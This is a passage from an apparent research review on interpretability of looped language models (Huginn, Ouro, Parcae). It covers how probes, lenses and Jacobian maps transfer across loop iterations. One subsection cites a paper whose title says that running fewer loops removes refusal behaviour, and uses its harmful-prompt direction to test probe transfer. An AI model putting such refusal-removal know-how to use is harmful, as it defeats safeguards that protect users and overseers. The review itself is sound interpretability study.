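In the first experiment, they multiplied the injected text by a factor α from a chosen iteration onward and left the state alone. With α at 0.25 or below, the model didn't produce its usual next token for any of the eight prompts, even when the change affected only the last four of the 16 iterations. At 0.75, it did for seven or eight of them. When they removed the injection from iteration 8 onward, the correct answer's median rank among all tokens fell from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

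Huginn never runs without its input in training, so removing the input could disrupt the whole computation and not just erase the memory. The answer might therefore be lost even if the state had stored it by iteration 7.

The second experiment avoids this problem by replacing the injected text with that of another prompt that differs by one word. Huginn then received a normal input at every iteration, but its state still came from the old prompt. The final output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, including those where the swap came at iteration 12. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one ranked first or close to first within about four.

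Huginn therefore retains old content for about two iterations once the input no longer supports it. A loop that converges to a fixed point set by its input would behave similarly, because changing the input moves the fixed point and the state follows. The swap doesn't show how long the state could hold content that the new input neither supported nor contradicted.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, found a similar contrast in more models by adding random noise to the loop's starting state at the last token of the prompt. A noise vector four times as long as the state made LoopUS and four versions of Ouro, none of which use injection, produce broken text or text unrelated to the prompt. Even noise 50 times as long as the state did not increase broken answers from Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted OLMo-2, which all use injection.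 These three models are robust partly because their loops always start from noise during training.

A loop can also learn to keep the text without injection. Huang and colleagues trained Huginn-like models with 730 million parameters, with and without injection. The model without injection received the encoded text only at the start, but after eight iterations it answered 62.0% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 59.5% for the model with injection. Injection helped more on tasks that depend on details of the prompt, such as writing code to a specification. Huginn therefore probably learned its short memory because the input was always available. Huang and colleagues measured only benchmark scores, so we don't know how the model without injection kept the text in its state.

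### Two ways to compare iterations

Wang and Reid also compared the maps themselves and found that whether a layer has the same effect in different iterations depends on where the effect is measured.

If a loop multiplies the state by a matrix A four times, a change made at the start of iteration 1 is multiplied by A⁴ by the time it reaches the final output, while a change made at the start of iteration 4 is multiplied only by A. These two maps differ even though the weights are the same. If each change is instead measured at the end of the iteration in which it was made, both maps are A. A comparison uses a matched offset when it measures each change after the same number of iterations.

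Ouro fits this pattern. The researchers treated each map as a long list of numbers and computed the cosine between pairs. For maps to the final output, the average cosine was 0.676 between executions of the same layer and 0.711 between all pairs. This comparison is slightly biased against same-layer pairs, which are 80 virtual layers apart on average, compared with 64 for all pairs. But similarity also fell smoothly with distance and didn't rise at multiples of 48, where the layers repeat, so Ouro's maps to the final output look like those of an ordinary 192-layer network.

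With matched offsets, the average cosine rose to 0.885. It was 0.932 for layers in the middle of the block and 0.988 between iterations 3 and 4. Maps with different offsets had an average cosine of 0.716, and random pairs 0.555. Huginn's maps to the ends of iterations 8 and 12 were almost identical at matched offsets, with a cosine of 0.9991. Shifting one set by a single iteration lowered this to 0.43.

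Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, provide separate evidence that the same small change can affect Huginn's output differently depending on the iteration in which it occurs, even when the iterations hold almost the same content. The keys and values that attention reads change very little between Huginn's late iterations, but the final prediction responded to errors in neighbouring iterations along nearly perpendicular directions, with an alignment of only 0.13.

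Wang and Reid conclude that a lens fitted at one iteration works at the others, which would save a lot of computation. This is approximately true for Ouro. For Huginn, the figure of 0.9991 comes from fairly late iterations, when many tokens' states may have nearly settled. If a layer receives the same state twice, its derivatives are the same both times. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether a lens from iteration 12 would work at iteration 1.

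### Similar maps do not guarantee fixed features

Matched maps can be identical while features change direction. For example, the two-dimensional loop turns every change by 60 degrees in every iteration, so its matched maps have a cosine of exactly 1, but the plurality direction is different each time. The maps describe what the block does to a change, but a feature's direction also depends on what earlier iterations did to it.

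Ouro gives a better reason to expect stable directions, at least for features tied to words, because its output layer reads the state at the end of every iteration. If the map to that point is nearly the same each time, then the direction J_vᵀu that promotes "Italy" must usually be nearly the same too. The argument is weaker for Huginn, whose output layer reads the state only after the coda.

Two maps can have a high cosine overall and still differ greatly in a few directions. If two length-preserving maps in D dimensions agree on all but k directions, and send each of those k to perpendicular outputs, their cosine is 1 − k/D. By this formula, Huginn's cosine of 0.9991 in 5,280 dimensions would allow about five such directions, and Ouro's 0.885 in 2,048 dimensions would allow about 235. Directions that both maps shrink affect the cosine even less. Wang and Reid found that the 32 directions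 Ouro's maps amplify most overlapped by 0.83–0.86 between iterations, compared with 0.016 for random sets. A feature outside those 32 could still change direction.

The drop in cosine to 0.43 in Huginn shows that adding an iteration to the path alters the map a great deal. If one iteration left most changes as they were, the map would hardly differ. Rotation would explain the drop, but so would uneven shrinking or disagreement between prompts.

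### Joining two average maps

On any single prompt, the chain rule says that the Jacobian from v to t is the product of the Jacobians on either side of an intermediate layer w:

J_{v→t} = J_{w→t} J_{v→w}

This rule need not hold for the averages. Suppose that on half of all prompts both steps leave a change alone, and on the other half both reverse it. The full path then preserves the change on every prompt, so its average map is the identity. But each step's average map is zero, so the product of the averages is also zero. The two results differ because the steps vary together from prompt to prompt.

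Wang and Reid tested how closely the averages follow the rule by computing the cosine between the direct map and the product. The cosine was 0.94–1.00 in Ouro with w at the end of an iteration, 0.69–0.95 in Qwen, and only 0.25–0.84 in Huginn with w at the end of an iteration. Ouro's maps can therefore be fitted one iteration at a time and multiplied together, while Huginn's have to be fitted over the whole distance. Even if every Huginn iteration had the same average map, squaring that map would not reliably give the map for two iterations.

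They interpret Ouro's result as a sign that each iteration passes on a self-contained summary, so they call its loop approximately Markovian, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one. But in any network of this kind, the states at all token positions, together with any injected input, determine everything that follows. The test measures only whether variation between prompts before the boundary is related to variation after it, and in Ouro it mostly isn't. That is consistent with decoding and re-encoding, but a high cosine doesn't mean that concepts cross the boundary, because the direct map and the product can both lose a concept such as Italy in the same way.

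### What two models can establish

The contrast between Ouro and Huginn rests on one pretrained model of each design. Wang and Reid repeated the Ouro measurements on a version trained further in reasoning and got similar results, including an average factorisation cosine of 0.962, against 0.971 for the original. But that version started from the original's weights, so it is not an independent test.

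Ouro and Huginn also differ in deep supervision, input injection, shared block size and training data. Deep supervision is a plausible cause of what happens at Ouro's boundary, since it explains why the state becomes readable exactly there. But the transport results can't rule out that Ouro's lack of input injection or its 48-layer block matters as much.

Some suitable models for a better test already exist. Viakhirev and colleagues trained small looped models that differ only in whether they normalise the state between iterations, and Huang and colleagues trained pairs of models that differ only in input injection. Neither group measured transport. Fitting the Jacobian lens to these models, and to a third pair that differs only in deep supervision, would show which of these choices determines whether a concept can pass from one iteration to the next along a predictable direction.

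## The same weights doing different work on different iterations

A probe can fail at a later iteration even if no feature has changed direction. Suppose a looped network is following a chain of links, and a researcher trains a probe at iteration 3 to read the third node in the chain. By iteration 5 the network has reached the fifth node, which it represents along the directions it used earlier for the third. The probe now reads the fifth node correctly, but the researcher's labels still name the third, so its score drops sharply. A steering vector can also fail without a change in direction if no layer uses the property it represents at the iteration where the researcher adds the vector.

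Shared weights allow this because the states entering a layer determine, for example, which tokens its attention reads.

### Redirecting a frozen block

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) trains small looped transformers on a graph where each node has one arrow leading to another node. Given a starting node, the model has to name the node eight hops away. The shared block has two layers and runs eight times in one version of the model and six in another. The training loss applies only to the final answer.

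To follow the walk, they applied the output layer after every iteration. In one plotted example from the eight-iteration design, the prediction moved forward by about one node per iteration, and in another by about two. The six-iteration design had to fit eight hops into six passes, so its predictions moved faster at some iterations than at others. When the loop ran past its usual length, the same weights that had advanced the walk kept the predictions at the answer.

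Wu and colleagues then tested whether the state entering the block controls what the block does next. They froze the model and inserted a small trained map J before one extra iteration:

h_{t+1} = F(J(h_t))

J multiplies each token's state by a matrix and adds a constant vector. It treats every token separately, so it can't look anything up in the graph, and the frozen block F still has to do that. One version of J was trained to make the extra iteration move one node past the answer, and another to make it move two. On graphs that weren't used to train either the model or J, the first version worked 99.6% of the time and the second 98.2%. Without J, the extra iteration moved one node forward in 48.2% of cases.

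J seems to draw on steps that the block has already learned, which vary with training, rather than doing the work itself. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models from identical starting weights. One model in each pair was trained only on the final answer, while the other was also trained to name the correct node after every iteration. With J, the models trained on every iteration moved one node forward 100% of the time but two nodes only 13.2% of the time. The models trained only on the final answer moved one node forward 66.5% of the time and two nodes 50.5% of the time.

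Much of the effect passes through attention. An attention head's output is its attention pattern multiplied by its values, which hold the content it reads from each token. Wu and colleagues ran the one-node and two-node versions on the same input and copied only the second layer's attention patterns from one run to the other. With patterns from the two-node run, the one-node run gave the two-node answer 65.9% of the time, up from 0.1%. The reverse swap raised one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These figures are averages over three models chosen because their predictions showed both kinds of step, so the models may not be typical. Much of the difference between the two computations in these models is in which tokens the layer reads, and the way those tokens encode their content can stay the same.

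A fixed J works less well each time it is reused. Applying the one-node map before two successive iterations gave the right node 93.6% of the time, but by the third iteration accuracy was 56.3%, and the two-node map's was 23.6%. Mixed sequences of the two maps were 10.1% accurate after eight iterations, about chance for ten nodes. Training the map for repeated use delayed the drop in accuracy but didn't prevent it. In a separate set of models, maps trained on iterations 1 to 16 were 97.4% accurate over iterations 9 to 16 and 35.1% accurate over iterations 17 to 32.

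This decay is relevant to any linear tool, since J is a linear map fitted to the states of particular iterations. J would fail in this way if the directions it reads slowly turned, or if small errors built up until the states no longer resembled its training data. One could fit a new J at a later iteration of an ordinary, unsteered run and see how much it differs from the old one.

### Which hop does a probe read?

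The permutation study *Inside the Loop* shows how much the work of a given iteration depends on the length of the loop. Its models also follow links, in this case around a cycle of 16 nodes. On eight-hop questions, a model with 16 iterations usually made about one hop per iteration and finished by iteration 12. A model with eight iterations needed about two for the first hop and later made two hops in a single iteration. A model with four iterations of a deeper block made several hops in each. After iteration 4, the walk can therefore have barely begun or already be complete, depending on the model.

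In one training run of the eight-iteration model, after iteration t the output layer predicted the node at hop t, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. The output layer's weights are the same at every iteration, so from iterations 4 to 7, at least, this model must have kept its current node in directions that those weights could read.

The output layer never gave a node the network had already passed a probability above 0.10, but newly trained probes could still read those nodes for about two more iterations. Their representations may have moved to directions that the output layer ignores, or they may have kept the same directions and grown weaker. Weakening could explain the low probabilities because the output layer's probabilities add up to 1, so a strong current node leaves little for the others.

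If the passed nodes did move, whether the basis changed depends on how we define the feature. "Node 11 is the current node" would keep its direction throughout, while "node 11 is the third node of the walk" would have one direction at iteration 3 and another at iteration 5. A researcher could separate these cases by training a probe to identify the current node at iteration 4 and testing whether it identifies the current node at iteration 6.

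I would not generalise far from this run, since the output layer tracked the walk clearly in only one run for each loop length. In the others it gave only the final answer, usually late in the loop. One 16-iteration model answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly even though probes never found hops 2 to 7. Either the model represented those hops in a form that linear probes can't detect, or it solved the problem another way.

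*Inside the Loop* also tested whether the model uses these states. The researchers ran a second prompt with the same links but a different starting node, and copied its states at the answer position into the model's processing of the original prompt. In two of three runs of the eight-iteration model, copying them after iteration 2 made the model give the second prompt's answer every time. In the third, the copy had to come after iteration 6.

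This shows that the answer depends on the copied states, but they could contain more than the current node. If they held only that, copying them into a prompt with different links should make the model continue the walk along the new links. This happened more often than chance in only one of five runs, at a rate of at most 19%. So it is not clear that later iterations take the current node from the state and apply a general hop to it.

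### A late query applied to early facts

In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) moved a more specific part of the computation between iterations of the pretrained Ouro models. They wrote short scenes with four people, four boxes and four colours, and asked questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?" The model has to find Bob's box and then its colour. Ouro-1.4B got 58.3% of these questions right after iteration 1 and 93.8% after iteration 3, while Ouro-2.6B went from 65.3% to 99.5%. Both models answered nearly all the one-step questions, such as which box Bob has, after one iteration.

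Attention compares a token's query with the key of each token it can read, and gives more weight to the values of tokens whose keys match closely. Mu and Wang replaced the final token's queries at iteration 1 with its queries from iteration 3, at the same layers and heads, and left the facts' iteration-1 keys and values unchanged. They used questions that the model got wrong after iteration 1 and right after iteration 3, so the score would be zero if the replacement had no effect.

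| Moved from iteration 3 to iteration 1 | Ouro-1.4B, now correct | Ouro-2.6B, now correct |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from the same question | 89.8% | 96.9% |
| Queries from a different question | 23.7% | 20.6% |
| Keys and values of the two relevant facts | 26.2% | 33.2% |

The first row is some of the best evidence so far that two of Ouro's iterations share a format. Queries and keys are matched by dot product, so an iteration-3 query can pick out the right fact among iteration-1 keys only if those keys encode the boxes along roughly the directions the query uses. If the facts had changed basis between the two iterations, the transplant should have failed. The iterations differ mostly in the final token's query.

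Mu and Wang examined what the late query carries by swapping it between scenes in which Bob has different boxes. When they put the query from one scene into a second, the model most often named the second scene's colour for the box Bob had in the first. The smaller model did this in 45.0% of cases and the larger in 48.0%, while they copied the first scene's answer in only 13.3% and 8.2%. The query seems to carry something like "look in box D". The swaps worked about as well at iteration 1 as at iteration 3, which also fits a shared format. But about a third of the larger model's predictions followed the position of a line in the text, so the query may partly point to a place in the text rather than to a box.

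Other results from Ouro-2.6B are harder to reconcile with a common format. When Mu and Wang froze the facts' values at iteration 1, two-step accuracy at iteration 3 fell below its iteration-1 level. Freezing the keys too restored 41% of the normal improvement. The early values must therefore contain something useful, but they work badly with keys from later iterations. Ouro-1.4B did not show this pattern.

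The effect was also much weaker on natural questions with real passages. Late queries fixed 33.6% of Ouro-2.6B's errors, compared with 19.4% for queries from another question, and they had almost no effect on Ouro-1.4B. Each layer received its own late query, so the experiment doesn't show that one vector, added once, would be enough.

### The cycle inside each iteration

Blayney and colleagues found that each layer as a whole tends to do the same kind of work at every iteration. The block therefore repeats a cycle of stages, although the experiments above might suggest that every iteration does something new.

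They measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. For a text of n tokens, their mixing score is

M = (1/(n − 1)) Σ H(a_i) / log i, summed over i = 2, …, n

where a_i is the list of attention weights that token i gives to itself and the tokens before it, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly those weights are spread. Dividing by log i, the largest possible entropy for i tokens, keeps the score between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means every token reads from a single place, and 1 means it reads evenly from everything available.

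In the retrofitted Llama, the score rises and falls across the layers of the block and then repeats the same profile at the next iteration. Blayney and colleagues compared such profiles with those of ordinary transformers, where each stage happens once over the full depth:

- Ouro's profile within one iteration resembles that of the Llama models, although Ouro learned it from scratch.
- The retrofitted models keep the stages of the models they came from. The prelude and coda handle the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones.
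- Parcae resembles a version of itself trained with a single iteration.
- Huginn does not resemble any ordinary model they examined.

They attribute Huginn's difference to its repeated normalisation, which keeps a few coordinates from growing extremely large. Such coordinates seem to drive the stages in ordinary transformers. In an ordinary model, removing the feed-forward part that creates these coordinates disrupted the stages, which gives the explanation some support.

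The contents of the state also follow a cycle. New probes for answers to science questions generally work best in the middle of the block, while the logit lens improves towards its end. In Ouro's later iterations, the logit lens gets worse over the first few layers and then recovers. The early layers evidently convert the state out of the form that predicts the next token, which agrees with Wang and Reid's account of re-encoding at the boundary. A logit lens can therefore fail at layer 5 and work at layer 20 of the same iteration, but we can infer little from this about whether layer 5 has changed since the previous iteration.

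The mixing score doesn't measure which tokens a layer reads. In the graph walk, a head could focus sharply on one node's record at iteration 2 and equally sharply on another's at iteration 3. The two scores would be identical even though the layer had retrieved different information, so repeated stages are compatible with Wu and colleagues' results.

Olszowiec and colleagues report a similar combination across eight looped models. Attention heads kept their roles throughout the loop, with at most a small shared drift, but what they attended to could change a lot. When a prompt stated the answer to its own question, none of the models attended to that answer especially strongly at iteration 1. In Ouro-1.4B, attention to it then rose sixteenfold within two iterations. Huginn reached about the same level more gradually, while Parcae and a retrofitted OLMo-2 did not attend to it especially strongly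 at any iteration.

Iterations that go through the same stages can also affect the output differently. In six of the eight models, the top prediction after the first iteration was already the final one for 76–89% of generated tokens. For these tokens, later iterations mostly changed the probability assigned to that prediction.

### Adding a step signal

Some designs tell the block which iteration it is on. The Universal Transformer adds a vector that encodes the step number, and several later models learn such a vector for each iteration. If τ_t is the vector for iteration t, the block receives

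x_t = h_t + τ_t

Adding the step vector τ_t to the states h_t and h′_t of a plural and a singular token leaves their difference, h_t − h′_t, unchanged. At the entrance to the block, the step vector therefore only shifts the mean. Because τ_t is a known parameter of the model, the researcher can correct a probe with weights w by subtracting w · τ_t from its scores.

The layers that follow can use this shift to change what they compute. Let p be 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and let the step vector supply a number s that is 1 at some iterations and 0 at others. A unit that computes max(0, p + s − 1) outputs p when s is 1 and 0 when s is 0. Plurality keeps the same direction at the block's input throughout, but the block uses it only at iterations where s is 1.

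A gain that depends on the step has a more direct effect. If the block multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, and G_t is the diagonal matrix of these gains at iteration t, the difference between the two tokens becomes

G_t h_t − G_t h′_t = G_t (h_t − h′_t)

Unequal gains change the direction of a feature's vector, whereas equal gains change only its length. If plurality lies along (1, 1) and the gains are 2 and 0.5, it moves to (2, 0.5), a turn of 31 degrees. This is a real change of basis, but it is easy to correct because the gains are also known parameters. Dividing each of the probe's weights by the corresponding gain restores the original scores.

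*LoopMTP* (2026) uses both kinds of signal. It appends the iteration number to each token's vector, then normalises the state with a separate LayerNorm for each iteration, so that each pass can adapt to the statistics of its own input. Xu and Sato (2024), in *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers*, give a theoretical reason for step-dependent scaling. They prove that a single looped layer of fixed size can approximate a broad class of functions on sequences as the number of iterations grows. Their error bound has extra terms for how sharply a token's output changes when only its context or only the token itself changes. These terms do not arise for ordinary transformers, and Xu and Sato treat them as a limitation of looping. To address it, they scale each iteration by amounts that depend on an encoding of the step number, which improved results in their experiments.

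A loop can do different work at different iterations without such a signal, evidently because the state itself contains enough information about progress. The models in *Inside the Loop* normally add a learned step vector. When the researchers removed it and retrained, three of four runs still solved the task, compared with five of five with it, and the hops still became readable in order. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) also trained looped transformers with and without a learned step vector. In both cases, accuracy on familiar problems levelled off after about two iterations, while accuracy on problems unlike those in training kept improving up to about 36.

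### Weights that differ slightly between iterations

A designer can also relax weight sharing. Le and colleagues write the relaxed loop as h_{r+1} = F_{θ,φ_r}(h_r), where θ is the shared set of weights and φ_r is a small set that belongs to iteration r alone. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, tested this with low-rank adapters. At iteration ℓ, each shared weight matrix W becomes

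W^(ℓ) = W + B^(ℓ) A^(ℓ)

B^(ℓ) is a tall, narrow matrix and A^(ℓ) a short, wide one, so their product has rank at most eight and responds to at most eight independent directions of the input. The adapters barely helped with two iterations but clearly helped with four and eight. In models with 300 million parameters, they added 1.1–4.3% to the parameter count outside the word vectors. Doubling the number of separate layers gave better predictions for about the same training compute, but added 51.4% to that count.

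The larger benefit at four and eight iterations suggests that strict sharing constrains the model more as the loop gets longer. Ekbote and colleagues did not measure whether the adapters change feature directions, and we can't infer it from this benefit.

By the earlier symmetry argument, strict weight sharing rules out most arbitrary rotations between iterations, and adapters loosen this restriction only a little. Suppose the state at one iteration is the state at another rotated by Q, and a layer compensates by using WQ⁻¹ in place of W. Its weights then change by W(Q⁻¹ − I). With separate adapters of rank eight, the weights at two iterations can differ by a matrix of rank at most 16. If W discards no information, as is usual for the first matrix of a feed-forward part, Q can then rotate at most 16 dimensions of the state and must leave the rest unchanged. Ekbote and colleagues' best variant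 lets each iteration mix all the adapters, which raises the limit to 64 in a loop of eight iterations.

Most features would therefore have to keep their directions unless rotating them helped the network. An adapter could still stop a layer from using a feature that it used one iteration earlier, and a probe on the layer's input would not detect this change.

### A loop that rotates by design

In one recent design, directions turn on purpose. Zemtsov and colleagues start from Parcae and argue that its diagonal matrix A gradually lines up everything the loop has written, so later iterations find it harder to tell old results apart. Their replacement rotates the state as it shrinks:

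h_{t+1} = F(A h_t + B e)

Here e is the prelude's output. The matrix A splits the coordinates into a few groups and pairs them up within each group. It rotates each pair by its own learned angle θ and shrinks all the pairs in a group by the same factor c, between 0 and 1. Within a group, A therefore preserves the angle between any two vectors, which is what Zemtsov and colleagues mean by keeping the state readable.

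They tested the design on a task in which the model must track 128 successive rearrangements of five objects and give their combined effect. When only even permutations were allowed, the model at 32 iterations got the final result right 69.2% of the time with Parcae's original matrix and 89.4% with the two-group rotating version. With all permutations allowed, the figures were 53.1% and 80.8%. The rotating version also helped in language models of three sizes. In the largest, with 370 million parameters, it lowered perplexity at 48 iterations from 14.90 to 12.37. Models with the original matrix gained almost nothing from iterations beyond the eighth, while those with the rotating one kept improving slightly.

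Rotation accounts for the smaller part of the gain. On the task with even permutations, accuracy rose by 20.2 percentage points in total. Making the coordinates in each group shrink together gave 11.8 points alone, and rotation alone gave 4.9. The number of groups also mattered a lot, and versions with four or eight groups did worse than the original.

What would a fixed probe read in such a loop? Zemtsov and colleagues did not fit one, but the equation gives an answer if we ignore the changes that the block itself makes. Suppose the network writes a feature once, in a single pair of coordinates, and a probe reads it well at that moment. After k more iterations, the probe's signal has been multiplied by

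cᵏ cos(kθ)

With θ = 60°, this is the earlier two-dimensional loop, where the probe is wrong after three iterations and right after six. A feature spread over several pairs behaves less regularly. If the components holding half of its squared length turn by 60 degrees per iteration and the rest turn by 35, its cosine with the original direction after six iterations is only 0.07, although the first components are back where they started. The feature is still perfectly "readable" in Zemtsov and colleagues' sense, because everything else in its group has kept the same angle to it. A fixed probe loses the signal because it does not turn with the state.

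Since A is known, a researcher could rotate the probe by the same angles and recover the signal, but the right rotation depends on when the network wrote the feature. If the network computes one token's property at iteration 2 and another's at iteration 5, the property lies along two different directions at iteration 8, and no single probe direction fits both.

Properties that come directly from the text behave differently, because the loop injects them again at every iteration. In the linear part of the loop, they still converge to the fixed direction found earlier for loops with input injection, even though A now rotates the state. A probe trained to detect plurality at iteration 20 could still work at iteration 30, while a probe for an intermediate result in the same model fails after one or two iterations.

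The trained block could learn to undo the rotation of a feature that it needs at every iteration. Zemtsov and colleagues checked the geometry of their trained models, but they measured only the matrix A, which preserves angles within each group whatever rotation angles it learns. Comparing a feature's direction in the full state with the direction that A alone predicts would show how much of the designed rotation survives training.

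## Reading features: probes and lenses fitted at one iteration

A linear probe can stay accurate after a fairly large change in a feature's direction. If two classes are well separated, a 30-degree turn lowers the probe's accuracy by about two percentage points. But a shift in the average state can reduce the same probe's accuracy to chance even if the direction doesn't turn, so the size of a drop in accuracy doesn't reliably indicate its cause.

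### What a turn costs a probe

Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common, and their average states lie a distance δ apart along v. States are normally distributed around these averages, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best linear probe measures how far a state lies along v and puts its threshold at the midpoint between the averages. It misclassifies a state only when the state lies more than δ/2 from its own average in the direction of the other, so its accuracy is Φ(δ / 2σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than z standard deviations above its mean.

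At a later iteration, let the averages keep the same midpoint and the same distance from each other, but lie along a direction at an angle θ to v. Measured along v, they are now only δ cos θ apart, while the scatter is still σ. The old probe's accuracy becomes

Φ(δ cos θ / 2σ)

| Turn | Accuracy if δ/σ = 2 | Accuracy if δ/σ = 4 | Accuracy if δ/σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 84.1% | 97.7% | 100.0% |
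| 30° | 80.7% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| 60° | 69.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 180° | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Near-perfect probe transfer is weak evidence that a feature has kept its direction, because a probe can still read a strong feature after a large turn. With δ/σ = 8, the old probe is still 97.7% accurate after the feature has turned by 60 degrees.

A probe's accuracy can also drop without the feature's direction turning. If δ/σ starts at 4 and the scatter then doubles, accuracy falls to 84.1%, the same as after a 60-degree turn. Training a new probe at the later iteration would distinguish the two cases, since its accuracy would be 97.7% after the turn but only 84.1% after the scatter doubled.

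Real states scatter much more in some directions than in others, so the relevant σ is the scatter along the probe's weights, which can also change between iterations. The formula is therefore best treated as a rough guide to how much accuracy a probe might lose at a given angle.

### What a shift of the mean costs

Now leave the feature's direction alone and add the same vector m to every state. If the probe's weights w have length 1, all its scores move by s = w · m. One class moves towards the threshold and the other away from it, so accuracy is

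½ Φ((δ/2 − s) / σ) + ½ Φ((δ/2 + s) / σ)

With δ/σ = 4, a shift of 2σ puts half of one class on the wrong side and lowers accuracy to 75%. A shift of 4σ lowers it to 51%, although the two classes are as far apart as before.

The shift does not affect a score based on ranking, usually AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen plural state scores higher than a randomly chosen singular one. In this example, AUROC stays at 99.8% however large the shift, but falls to 92.1% if the feature turns by 60 degrees. Comparing accuracy with AUROC is therefore a quick first check for telling a shift from a turn.

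Recentring restores the probe's accuracy. The researcher averages the states of the same tokens at both iterations, subtracts the earlier average from the later one to get m, and subtracts m from the later states before running the probe. This requires no labels, but both averages must come from the same tokens. If the later average came from different text in which 90% of the subjects were plural, it would lie 0.4δ too far towards the plural side, and the probe would get only 83% right on balanced text after recentring.

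### Moving a direction between Ouro's iterations

Few studies have fitted a probe or lens at one iteration and tested it at another. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) includes such a test on three Ouro models. It finds the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts at full depth, then uses that direction to rank the prompts by their states after one iteration.

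| Model | Similarity of early and late directions | AUROC of new probe at iteration 1 | AUROC of late direction at iteration 1 | AUROC predicted from the similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.412 | 0.960 | 0.880 | 0.76 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.486 | 0.967 | 0.887 | 0.81 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.842 | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.96 |

The last column is the predicted AUROC, Φ(δ cos θ / √2 σ), which treats the similarity as a cosine and assumes equal scatter in all directions. The prediction is close for the largest model. In the two smaller models, the late direction has a considerably higher AUROC than an angle of 60 to 66 degrees would predict, possibly because the feature turned partly through directions in which the prompts hardly vary, or because the early direction is a noisy estimate.

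The paper concludes that later iterations change the direction of the information but add little to it. This is better evidence for a change of basis than Kirin's transfer results for Ouro, where the signal at iteration 1 was so weak that a probe trained there was probably just inaccurate. Here a new probe reads iteration 1 almost perfectly, yet the late direction still loses 0.08 in both smaller models.

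However, the two directions may not represent quite the same property. By the last iteration, the state probably also reflects whether the model is about to refuse, which is closely related to harmfulness but not identical to it. If the late direction mixes the two properties, it would read harmfulness imperfectly at iteration 1 even if the direction for harmfulness had never changed.

Later iterations look more alike. When Kirin moved probes among iterations 2, 3 and 4, accuracy did not measurably change in either direction. The earlier version of Kirin's paper, which tested only moves to later iterations, concluded that the first iteration used different coordinates. Kirin dropped that conclusion after testing the reverse moves. On three other Ouro models, probes from iteration 1 lost 0.18–0.25 in accuracy at iteration 4, but without reverse tests, these losses could again come from a weak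 early signal.

I would be fairly comfortable using a probe fitted at iteration 2 of Ouro to read iteration 4, and much less comfortable using one fitted at iteration 1. But Kirin's evidence for this covers only one property, the quality of a finished answer.

### Two readers for the same Huginn states

A lens can also serve as a fixed reader. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens and what they call the coda lens to every virtual layer of Huginn while it answered questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" The coda lens runs the state through Huginn's two coda layers before applying the output matrix. They instructed the model to give only the answer and ran it for 16 iterations.

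Over 100 questions, they recorded how highly each lens ranked the token the model went on to produce. They also checked whether the top five tokens looked like the start of a number.

| Layer of the shared block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | Mostly numbers | Almost no numbers |
| Third | Mostly numbers | Final token still ranked poorly |
| Fourth | Almost no numbers | Nearly all numbers |

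At the fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave five digits from the same state. At the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave general words such as "answer" and "clarification".

The coda lens works at the fourth layer because the coda normally receives only that layer's output. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer represents information differently because it feeds both the coda and the next iteration. They conclude that researchers must check a lens separately at each layer.

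This disagreement between layers is compatible with the near-identical transport maps that Wang and Reid found in Huginn, because the two results compare different things. The maps matched when they started from the same layer in different iterations, whereas Lu and colleagues' sharpest contrast is between the third and fourth layers of the same iteration. If every layer has its own format and keeps it on every pass, a plot over virtual layers will zigzag with a period of four, as Lu and colleagues found. A lens for Huginn may therefore need four versions, one for each layer, but probably not 64. The zigzag alone can't establish this, since a lens could perform equally well at two iterations even if the states had changed in other ways.

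The logit lens could also fail at the fourth layer because the states have shifted rather than turned. If that layer adds the same large vector to every state, the output matrix will promote the same irrelevant words for every question. One way to test this is to subtract the layer's average state before applying the lens and see whether the digits reappear.

Wang and Reid found that, on eight chat prompts, the probability the logit lens gave to Huginn's next token peaked at the fourth layer of each iteration, where Lu and colleagues' lens failed. The kind of text could explain the difference, because an average over ordinary prose includes many easily predicted words, while the arithmetic test looks only at the answer. Until someone runs both tests on the same prompts, we can't safely conclude that the logit lens generally fails at Huginn's fourth layer.

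Lu and colleagues also looked for signs that Huginn calculates step by step. If it does, then for 2 * 3 + 1 the intermediate result, 6, should become readable before the answer, 7. Across 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, both numbers rose quickly in the rankings, without a clear stage when only the intermediate result was readable. They take this as limited evidence for hidden reasoning steps. But fixed lenses can miss steps that a trained probe would find. In the permutation models described earlier, for example, newly trained probes often read intermediate nodes that were barely readable through the output layer.

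### Training a new probe everywhere

Blayney and colleagues avoided the problem of fixed readers by training a new probe at every virtual layer. They tested both the probes and the logit lens on the same ARC-Easy questions. For the lens, they appended each candidate answer and compared the probabilities it assigned to the answers. The probes generally did best in the middle of the block, while the lens's accuracy followed a U shape in Ouro's later iterations.

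Together, the curves suggest that the middle of the block holds information about the answer along directions that the output matrix doesn't read. If the information had disappeared, the new probes should have become worse too. The comparison is imperfect because the probes used an average over all the tokens of a question and answer, while the logit lens scored the answer's tokens one by one.

The accuracy of probes trained separately at each iteration can't show whether a feature kept its direction. If one loop leaves plurality along v and another rotates it by 60 degrees on every pass, then with δ/σ = 4, these probes would get 97.7% right at every iteration of both loops, even though their weights would change from iteration to iteration in the second.

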